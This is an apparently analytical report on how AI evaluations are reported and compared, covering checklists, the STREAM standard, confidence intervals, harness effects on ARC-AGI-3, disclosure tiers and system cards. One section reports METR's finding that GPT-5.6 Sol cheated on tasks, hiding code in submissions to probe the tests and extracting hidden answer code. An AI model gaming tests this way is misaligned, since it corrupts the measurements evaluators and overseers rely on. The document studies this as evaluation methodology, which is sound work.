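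Poor reporting can also hide good methods. The researchers may have concealed the random sequence properly but not mentioned it in the article, to save space. An outsider could investigate this by comparing the article with the trial's protocol, the detailed plan the researchers wrote for it. But only 31.1% of the immunotherapy articles told readers how to get the protocol. If one of the other articles doesn't mention concealment, readers can't easily tell whether the researchers forgot to do it or just didn't report it.

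### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

In 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist with each submission. They had to state whether their paper included, for example, clearly defined error bars and a description of how they ran their experiments. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe the results for that year's 6,743 submissions and conclude that they have no firm evidence that the checklist affected the quality of the work.

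Some of the answers were wrong. About 40% of authors said they had provided their code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions. Reviewers can overlook a link, so the claim probably wasn't false for all of the other 28.5%. Only 34% of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate a submission.

Other answers were presumably honest but revealed weak practice. For 87% of submissions, authors said that they clearly defined the measures they reported, but for 36%, they said that error bars didn't apply to their results. Only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical, so many of that 36% must have reported experiments without treating uncertainty as relevant. Having to answer the question did not change these authors' minds, at least before they submitted.

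The share of NeurIPS papers with code at publication rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. But NeurIPS had also introduced a policy of expecting code with accepted papers, which is a more obvious cause than the checklist.

A similar checklist for language-processing research has a longer record. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to it from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the rate of each item in accepted papers with its rate in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Eight of the ten items they could compare were more common after the checklist was introduced.

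The comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit, because the later figures are self-reported. About 46% of authors claimed to link to their code, but if they overclaimed as much as the NeurIPS authors seemed to, the true figure would be about 33%. Magnusson and colleagues found little change between the four conferences, and they suspect that reporting improved at first and then stagnated.

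Some answers also appeared careless. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with only "yes" answers were accepted less often than this trend would suggest. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit, and giving the same answer throughout was the quickest way to do it.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, avoid the problem of self-reporting. They used a language model to look for seven kinds of documentation in 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a sample of its answers by hand. The share of papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. But much of this improvement started before the checklists did. These are the trends at NeurIPS, in percentage points per year:

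| What the paper documents | 2014–2018, before the checklist | 2019–2024, after it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 |
| Set-up of the experiment | −0.80 | 3.06 |
| How the authors divided the data for training and testing | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| Pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm) | −0.94 | 0.59 |

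Code sharing at NeurIPS was already growing by about five percentage points a year before the checklist, and it continued at almost the same pace afterward. Only descriptions of hardware changed sharply. The checklist probably had something to do with that, but authors can describe their hardware in a sentence without changing the experiment.

NeurIPS also looks better than the other conferences. Across all five, only 15 of the 35 trends were steeper after the organisers introduced a checklist or, at one conference, an optional statement on reproducibility. Some trends had little room to rise, since 91% of papers used open datasets by 2024. Several conferences had only two to four years of data after the change, which makes their trends unreliable.

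Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the decade. They multiplied the number of papers in each category by success rates from an earlier study, without trying to reproduce the papers. Researchers in that study reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data and 5 of 15 with open data only. Because the first rate comes from only seven papers, the true rate could plausibly be below 50%. The calculation also assumes that these rates stayed constant, so it would show an improvement even if the shared code had got worse.

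### What happens when someone checks the answers

Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, did so in 2025 with a newer checklist that also covers ethics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the answers for 3,214 papers. In 15.5% of the checklists for the main conference track, at least one answer contradicted another (the paper's abstract gives 6%). For example, an author might state that the study involved no human participants or annotators, and then that an ethics board had approved how it collected data from them.

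Authors were also supposed to explain many of their "no" answers, and 44.9% of these explanations were missing or very short. Length is a crude test, because a few words are sometimes enough. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, although an author may have got the detailed answer right and ticked the wrong box for the general one. Publishing the answers didn't make all authors careful. Jinnath and Zhao had no comparable private answers, so we don't know whether it made them more careful than before.

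At NeurIPS 2024, authors could have an AI assistant compare their checklist answers with their paper before they submitted it. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reports that authors volunteered 234 papers. Of the 78 people who answered a survey afterwards, over 70% found the assistant useful and over 70% said they would revise their paper or their answers. In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to the assistant twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time.

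These authors were volunteers, and the ones who answered the survey may have liked the tool more than the others did. The study had no comparison group. Longer justifications are also weak evidence of better research. When Goldberg and colleagues had an AI rewrite the justifications to get a better assessment, the assistant judged them significantly more leniently. The assistant read only the paper, so it could check whether authors claimed to report error bars but not whether the error bars were right. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) raises this objection and adds that someone who had invented their results could complete a checklist just as easily.

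STAI-X, a machine-learning conference, went further in 2026 by running the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes the process for 36 accepted papers. For each table and figure of results, each paper's authors named the command that would reproduce it, the expected output and how far the numbers might vary. An AI agent then examined the code and ran it where feasible, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors.

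The check failed for 85 of the 133 results. For 68 of these, the agent saw no reason to ask the authors for anything. Some experiments take too long to rerun or depend on private data, and an author who has declared this has done nothing wrong. The reviewers raised 20 issues with ten papers, including missing code, programs that crashed, and differences between the code and the paper. The authors fixed or explained all of them, though nobody could confirm that every result was fully reproducible.

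This is better evidence of a change in the work itself, because some authors corrected their code. But they did so after someone had found the faults. All ten papers had completed checklists, so filling in the form had not prevented the problems. The declarations were still useful because they gave the agent something specific to test. The authors also had a strong reason to respond, since STAI-X would not publish a paper with an unresolved issue.

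The audit tested whether the code produced the results in the paper, not whether the experiments measured what they should. In the invented example of the faulty answer key, the developer's code would have reproduced the 55% score every time.

### Where the comparison with AI evaluation breaks down

A journal or conference can refuse to publish a paper, but an AI developer publishes its own model report, so no editor can send it back for lacking a confidence interval. STREAM's graders can give the report a low score, which may embarrass the developer, but they can't block the release of the report or the model.

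One small comparison suggests that the power to refuse noncompliant reports matters. *Using the STROBE statement to assess reporting in blindness prevalence surveys* scored 89 articles for completeness and grouped them by the journal's policy. The ten articles in PLOS ONE, the only journal that required authors to follow STROBE, averaged 68.2%. Eight articles in journals that recommended it averaged 53.1%, and 64 articles in journals that didn't mention it averaged 60.9%. PLOS ONE may differ from the other journals in many ways, so the requirement might not explain its higher average. But the figures give no evidence that recommending a standard helps, and STREAM is only a recommendation for most developers.

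Clinical trial methods are also more settled than AI evaluation methods. Researchers broadly agree on how and why to conceal the random allocation sequence. The CONSORT item on concealment therefore points researchers to a known good practice, and readers can tell from an honest answer whether the trial followed it. AI researchers have no similar agreement on how much elicitation is enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Even if a developer describes its prompts and computing budget in full, experts may still disagree about whether they were adequate.

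If STREAM does improve how evaluations are done, it will probably first improve routine steps where the right practice is clear, such as having a second person check the answer key. It is less likely to directly improve elicitation or the choice of a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues argue that detailed reports also help evaluators learn from one another, and a young field has more to gain from this than an old one. That seems right, but the benefit depends on other evaluators reading the reports and changing their own tests, which could take years.

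STREAM's effects will also be harder to measure than CONSORT's. The Cochrane reviewers could compare thousands of trials in journals that did and didn't endorse CONSORT. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and STREAM became available to all of them at the same time. If their reports become more complete than the three that Reed and colleagues graded, the cause could be STREAM, new laws or public criticism. Independent experts could test the conduct of evaluations more directly by rechecking a random sample of each developer's answer keys every year and recording whether the error rate falls.

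## Can results from different reports be compared?

Two reports can give scores on the same benchmark even though the evaluators ran it differently. Before concluding that one model is more capable than another, a reader has to check that the evaluators tested both in the same way, or that the differences don't affect the comparison.

| What should match | How a mismatch can mislead |
|---|---|
| Test items | Scores on the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath aren't on the same scale |
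| Scoring | Picking one answer to a virology question is easier than identifying every correct one |
| Harness | One harness keeps a model's earlier reasoning, while another discards it after every step |
| Elicitation | One evaluator adapts the prompt to the model, while another uses a generic prompt |
| Computing budget | A model allowed four attempts, or more reasoning per attempt, usually scores higher |
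| Statistical method | One report gives the average of several runs, while another gives the best run |

Results for the same model may not be comparable if different companies hosted it. To save money, some hosts reduce the amount of text the model can handle or store its numbers less precisely. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can materially change the model's capabilities. It advises evaluators to record which host they used and to check a few early results against published scores before running the whole test.

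### When to standardise the test

The warning comes from *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the network's guidance for outside evaluators, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in July 2026. The guidance recommends that evaluators always score every model's answers with the same criteria and grader. It recommends standardising the prompts and settings that produce the answers only when the question calls for it, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another.

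Suppose model A scores 80% with a short prompt and 72% with a detailed one, while model B scores 70% and 82%. A leads by ten points if both models get the short prompt, and B leads by ten if both get the detailed one. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, B leads by two. A company that can't change the prompt in its product should compare the models on that prompt. Someone assessing a dangerous capability should compare the models' best scores, since a determined user will try many prompts.

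When evaluators adapt the prompt to each model, they may try harder with one model than another, or find a prompt that works only on the questions used to choose it. The network therefore tells evaluators to record every setting they tried, choose prompts using about 70–80% of the questions, and report the score on the rest. On a 100-question test, that leaves about 25 questions for the reported score, and a score of around 83% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large test can use a smaller share for choosing prompts. But on a short test, setting questions aside to find better prompts makes the comparison between models much less precise.

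### Is 87 out of 100 better than 83?

In an example from the AAIMES Network, a score of 83 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival model's 87 doesn't show that the rival is better. The rival's interval, calculated the same way, is about 79% to 92%, which overlaps with the first.

Here the overlap leads to the right conclusion, but overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference could be due to chance. If the models had scored 830 and 870 on a test of 1,000 questions, their intervals would be about 80.5–85.2% and 84.8–88.9%. These overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference between the models, about 0.9 to 7.1 points, excludes zero.

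Readers therefore need the uncertainty of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends calculating it from the models' results on the same questions. In terms of the correlation *r* between the two models' results, the standard error is

SE(A − B) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2*r* × SE(A) × SE(B)].

Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so *r* is usually positive and the last term reduces the error. In the 1,000-question example, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the margin of error for the difference from 3.1 points to 2.2. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it by about the same amount.

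Someone comparing two companies' reports usually can't do this calculation, because it requires the results for each question. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators who test several models publish the differences between them, with the standard errors and correlations. A company that tests only its own model would have to publish its results for each question instead.

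Even these results couldn't establish which model is better from the original 100 questions. In the best case for the rival, it answered all 83 questions that the first model got right, and 4 more. If the two models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight. Longer tests help, but *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, says that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

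### Accuracy on the benchmark and on similar questions

Two evaluators can also calculate different intervals from the same answers, because they may be estimating different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included.

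If each model in the 83-to-87 example always gave the same answer to the same question, we could be certain that the rival's benchmark accuracy was exactly four points higher. But another 100 questions of the same kind might favour the first model, so we still couldn't say which has the higher generalized accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of real models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

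The usual method of calculating a standard error divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator can narrow either interval by asking each question several times, but repetition can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of questions in the benchmark.

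Keller and colleagues also tested a method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between repeated attempts at the same question from variation between questions, which an average doesn't show. For example, a group of models averaged about 83% both on reasoning tasks about tables of data and on tasks about logical fallacies. Their results on the table tasks varied less when they repeated a question, but more from one question to another, than their results on the fallacy tasks.

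*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the Princeton researchers who urged NIST to cover reliability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways. One may always fail the same tasks, which users can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably. In a study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

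Most readers need generalized accuracy because they plan to use a model on more than the benchmark's questions. STREAM requires a confidence interval or a similar measure of uncertainty, so a report could presumably meet the requirement with an interval for either quantity. If one company gives an interval for benchmark accuracy and another for generalized accuracy, the first company's result will look more precise even if the evidence is equally strong. Each report should specify which quantity its interval describes.

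### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Changing the harness can shift a score by far more than these margins of error. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

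ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had used two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long histories. The table gives the score at each reasoning setting and the total cost to the nearest thousand dollars:

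| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

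The two headline scores are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. Using the same effort setting doesn't equalize the computing budget, since medium effort cost about two and a half times as much with the Standard harness as with the other. Effort had a large effect on the score with the Standard harness and almost none with the other, so a reader who saw the scores for only one harness could easily misjudge how much extra reasoning helps Astra.

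Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from a different harness, called Standard, and acknowledges that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

Sol would probably have done better with OpenAI's features too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% with ARC Prize's harness to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. But ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, semi-private set of games, so Sol's 38.3% isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9%.

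OpenAI argues that the generic harness misrepresents its models. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product keep that reasoning. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a shared interface allows consistent comparison between companies, and that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

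Both have a point, because they want to know different things. The Standard harness runs every model the same way, but it may handicap a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than one that wasn't. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers can achieve, but to compare it with a rival's model, we would need the rival's score with its own best software. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra may have no advantage under those conditions. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with clear labels.

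### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Evaluators who follow the advice to score every model the same way can still get a misleading comparison. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says the model's cheating made the result hard to interpret.

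METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
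|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When a model cheats, the evaluator doesn't find out whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, so Sol's score would be based on a different set of tasks from other models' scores.

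METR's usual rule gives the most consistent scoring. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under that rule. But Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. If two models are equally capable, the rule will tend to give a shorter time horizon to the one that cheats more often, so the comparison mixes differences in ability with differences in tendency to cheat.

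METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks influences how often models cheat, so two evaluators with identical scoring rules could get different time horizons.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Its usual scoring rule gives 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, which excludes the 71 hours METR gets by discarding the cheating attempts. The interval accounts for chance in the results but not for uncertainty about which scoring rule to use. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours and its interval, the figure would have been accurate and could have gone in a table beside other models' figures, but readers would not have known how much it depended on one scoring decision.

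### How often organisations disagree

Few results can be compared across parties, because only 1.8% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the Evaluation Cards database have scores from more than one party. Ghosh and colleagues give two very different rates of disagreement for those pairs. By one count, scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range in 7.2% of the pairs. By the other, they differed by that much in 94 of 181 groups of scores (51.9%), where each group contains several organisations' scores for the same model, benchmark and metric.

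The difference probably comes from the denominators. The 1.8% amounts to about 900 pairs, and 7.2% of those is about 65. The 181 groups can't belong to more than 181 pairs, so in at least 700 of the 900 pairs, no two organisations seem to have reported scores on the same metric. Those pairs can't show a disagreement, but they count as agreement in the 7.2% figure. One pair can have several metrics, so the 94 groups could easily all come from the 65 pairs.

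So 51.9% is the better estimate of how often organisations' scores disagree when they can be compared. It is still a poor estimate for benchmarks in general, because the sample is small and organisations may be more likely to retest popular or disputed results. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the database had results from at least two organisations for 166 models, and the software flagged disagreements for only 6.

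Some disagreements are far too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the 500 problems of MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. For Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, one organisation reported 20.9% and another 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their software can also mistake different benchmarks for the same one, which would exaggerate disagreement. Because most results lack the settings needed to rerun them, readers often can't tell which explanation is right.

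### What a common format can achieve

If every developer recorded its harness, prompts, budget and statistical method in the same places, readers could quickly see whether two scores came from similar tests and avoid errors like comparing 99.9% with 7.8%. But when the conditions differ, knowing the differences doesn't tell readers how to adjust for them. Someone had to run Astra with both harnesses to learn that it scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, because nobody could have predicted those scores from descriptions of the harnesses.

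A common format could also record corrections. TNW cites a Fortune investigation that found OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. The FrontierMath score for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The revised score for Sol on a test of hacking skill came from a reasoning setting that OpenAI doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who says that figures often shift in the last hours before a launch, suggests requiring companies to explain what changed. Readers could then tell whether a new figure reflected a corrected mistake or a different test.

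Requiring everyone to use the same harness and prompts would make scores easier to compare, but it could make them less valid. The common set-up might omit features a model needs to perform well, and companies could train their models for that set-up without improving them for other uses. The AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid standardisation could encourage gaming and limit innovation.

For general comparisons, ARC Prize's solution of reporting one score under common conditions and another with each model's best set-up seems best. It costs more, and Astra's highest-scoring runs alone cost about $45,000 in total. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability and can afford only one set-up should use the model's best one, because a low score in a harness that discards the model's reasoning is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone with a better harness.

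## How much detail should be published, and for whom?

Anyone who wants to check or compare results needs the questions, prompts and settings behind them. Evaluators can't always publish these, because some test material is dangerous, some becomes useless once it is public, and some is a trade secret.

### Reasons to withhold

A test of weapons-related knowledge can contain that knowledge, such as detailed instructions for a critical step in an attack. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also covers "attention hazards", in which a report alerts malicious people to a use of AI they hadn't considered.

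Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. The AAIMES Network proposes that evaluators keep part of each test private. They can then compare a model's scores on the two parts. A model that scores 85% on the public questions and 65% on equally hard private ones was probably trained on the public ones. Developers can use even a small public sample to generate similar questions for training, so the private part has to be large, though evaluators still disagree about how large.

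A developer may also want to stop competitors from copying its prompts, software or private tests. Outsiders should be most sceptical of this reason, because a company could just as easily use it to hide a weak test.

Some of these reasons last longer than others. Once a developer retires a test, contamination is no longer a reason to keep the questions private, but instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous.

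### Who should see what

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into three tiers, based on discussions with experts and the preliminary views of its member companies. An asterisk marks items that could move to another tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, methods and results for public benchmarks, limitations |
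| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, elicitation techniques\* |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards | Specific weaknesses in the model\*, training data, private datasets |

Naming the tested model is normally good practice, but it could direct attackers to a model with a serious weakness. The forum suggests that developers disclose such a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

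Many experts wanted elicitation techniques in the public tier, but there was no consensus. The forum therefore suggests publishing only general information, such as the hours spent or whether the model had tools. STREAM asks for much more detail. Someone who knows only that a team spent 200 hours on elicitation can't tell whether it missed an obvious technique.

Restricting access to the interpretation of results causes a bigger problem. The forum would publish the main scores and the overall risk level but keep most of the detailed interpretation within trusted networks. The public would then learn the developer's conclusion but not why the developer thinks the scores support it.

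Some experts argued for more openness whenever a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. That seems right. Such a claim can justify weaker safeguards, so a mistake could be harmful. A model's failed answers also usually help attackers less than its successful ones, though the questions may still be sensitive.

The AAIMES Network post, written by its Canadian member, recommends as much transparency as possible, with specific exceptions, whereas the forum would share information more widely only when it is confident that doing so is safe. The post advises evaluators to decide separately how much to disclose to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the system's developer. To fix its safeguards, a developer needs the exact prompts that broke them, but a general description is enough for the public. If a dataset is too dangerous to publish, evaluators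 should explain how they built and validated it, and perhaps provide synthetic examples.

### What an attestation tells the reader

STREAM lets developers redact sensitive details and have an independent party vouch for what is missing. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample question that asks for a way to modify a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the trait removed. In the sample answer, notes on the number of steps and words replace the technical content. A line below puts the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers can see that the test requires long, detailed answers and that this question is of typical difficulty, but they can't tell whether the answer is correct.

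The developer has to confirm in its report that it gave the withheld information to the independent party, but McCaslin and colleagues are vague about what that party should attest to. The attestation has to be "relevant to this information", and their reporting template has no space for it. For techniques that bypass safeguards, a footnote requires only that the developer share the details with at least one outside party, whereas another footnote calls for the much stronger claim that elicitation was rigorous.

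Suppose that a developer withholds its questions and prompts but shows them to a government institute. What a reader can conclude depends on what the institute states:

| The institute's statement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| It received the questions and prompts | The material exists, and someone outside the company has it |
| It compared them with the report and found no discrepancies | The report's description of them is probably true |
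| Its virologists checked 50 randomly chosen answers and found no errors | Few entries in the answer key are wrong |
| It considers the prompts adequate for the threat in question | Outside experts think this part of the evaluation is sound |
| It agrees that the results rule out the capability | Outside experts think the conclusion is supported |

A narrow statement can be very useful. In the earlier example of the faulty answer key, the developer's conclusion would fail if more than about 11% of the answers in the key were wrong. If 11% were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 50 randomly chosen answers would be about 0.3%. An attestation that such a check found no errors would therefore answer the critic's main objection without revealing any questions.

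If the report states only that an institute "reviewed" the biology evaluations, a reader can conclude that the institute saw some material, but not whether it spent a month rechecking answers or an afternoon reading a summary. To be useful, an attestation should specify the model version, the material the reviewers saw, the checks they made and any objections they still have.

### Long reports and their summaries

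The original model card proposal described a document of one or two pages, and many cards are still about that long. *Learning From the Best* (2026) reports a median card length of 451 words for the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and 483 words for the most liked.

System cards for leading models are far longer. The contents list in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to page 210. At two minutes a page, reading the card would take seven hours. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi says that model's card is 244 pages long. It came out only six weeks after the previous model, and he chose to focus on what had changed. Developers could make this easier by listing the changes themselves.

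A long report can still omit important results. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, contrasts Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, but complains that both companies mention tests without giving the results.

Few readers need a whole system card. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the chemical and biological evaluations start on page 17 and run for about 16 pages. But a reader who turns straight to them could miss a note on page 12 that the evaluations used the final version of the model unless stated otherwise. Clear cross-references would probably help this reader more than a shorter report.

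The same card's four-page executive summary includes Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of the second biology threshold and the company's admission of some uncertainty, but none of the biology scores. Policymakers can take a minute or two to learn what Anthropic decided, but they have to read further to find out why.

A summary can also contradict the full text. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 because the summary called the alignment risk (roughly, the risk from the model acting against its developers' intentions) "low" while the main text called it "very low". In September, Anthropic raised its assessment from very low to low for the 5.1 models. Someone who had read only the uncorrected summary in June would have seen "low" both times and missed the increase.

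Researchers have done little to test how well readers understand these documents. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compares a short card with a full report on the risks and benefits of particular uses of AI, based on 235 responses from developers, compliance experts and ordinary people. Developers gave the card an average usability score of 67 out of 100 and the report 59. A typical score on this scale is about 68, so the card's usability was about average. Some participants found the card too simple for complex decisions.

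In a pilot for *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), practitioners preferred a restructured model card for quick understanding in 58 of 62 judgements. The judgements cover three tasks with 20 or 21 responses each. If the same people did all three, the evidence is weaker than 62 independent judgements would be. The researchers don't consider the result definitive. Because preferring a document is different from understanding it, a better test would ask people to find a specific fact in a system card, such as whether the safeguards were on, and record how many get it right.

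### Two views of the same record

Ghosh and colleagues try to serve different readers by displaying each record in their Evaluation Cards database in two ways. The default summary mode, for policymakers and other non-specialists, describes in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Research mode adds the missing settings, scoring details and any differences in set-up that might explain why two scores differ.

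The modes are based on interviews with technical and policy specialists between February and April 2026. The paper reports 12 interviewees in the main text and participant list but ten in the abstract and limitations section. Almost all the technical interviewees wanted to know whether they could reproduce a result. The policy interviewees wanted clear conclusions because policymakers have little time to piece together technical details.

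The interviewees also tried the tool, and their comments were generally positive. One thought it would save a huge amount of time. But Ghosh and colleagues recruited them through their own networks and have not yet done a systematic usability test. The interviews are good evidence of what some professionals want, but weak evidence that either mode helps them make better decisions.

Simplifying a technical warning can make it inaccurate. For example, a missing temperature setting alone triggers the reproducibility warning, which appears in summary mode as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." That would be false if the report included the full prompt.

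The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide to the tool, gives mostly cautious advice. It says the cards don't certify a model as safe or replace an audit, and that a missing value isn't a low score. But it treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim intentionally not made", which is unfair to a developer that published the detail somewhere the database doesn't cover.

### Deadlines and box-ticking

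Detailed reporting takes time, often just before a release. For a report on six multiple-choice biology tests, each with a human baseline, STREAM has 15 applicable criteria per test and five for the overall interpretation, or 95 in total. At ten minutes each, they would take about two working days. They could take less time, since some answers apply to every test, or much more if nobody recorded the details when the tests were run. Two days is little compared with the work of running the tests, but McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to consider results before a release. Those teams could use the time spent on reporting to look for mistakes in the tests instead.

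Detailed reports also need checking, because developers make mistakes in the details they publish. One section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of a million tokens, which Anthropic changed to an unlimited budget six days after the card's publication date. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first wrote that it had trained only on the public training puzzles of the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, when it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The reported scores came from a separate set of puzzles that it had not trained on.

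A template saves time, but it can also make careless answers easier. In STREAM's template, developers complete a sentence saying whether "some" or "no" notable disagreements arose over the results. If they choose "some", they have to describe the disagreements and how they resolved them. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, three of eight team members dissented, and their objections went to an outside panel and then to the chief executive. Developers who choose "no" can move on to the next sentence and still get half a point, and readers can't tell whether the team agreed or just chose the quicker answer.

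The AAIMES Network expects evaluators to use templates more often but wants the templates to remain flexible. Flexibility would let evaluators describe problems the template doesn't cover, but it wouldn't prevent careless answers. Those are easier to spot when a template asks for checkable facts, such as the date a team received the results and the date the model was released.

Ghosh and colleagues also worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation. They avoid letter grades for this reason. But model pages in their tool have a badge with the percentage of results that are fully documented, and a developer could still advertise that figure as a safety rating.

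### One result reported three ways

McCaslin and colleagues' sample texts about a fictional model, Apex 2.7, show how much a reader's conclusion can depend on the level of detail. Suppose they all describe the same biology test, which has 48 long-answer questions.

A headline might be that Apex scored 47.3% and human experts scored 62%. A reader would conclude that Apex is well below expert level.

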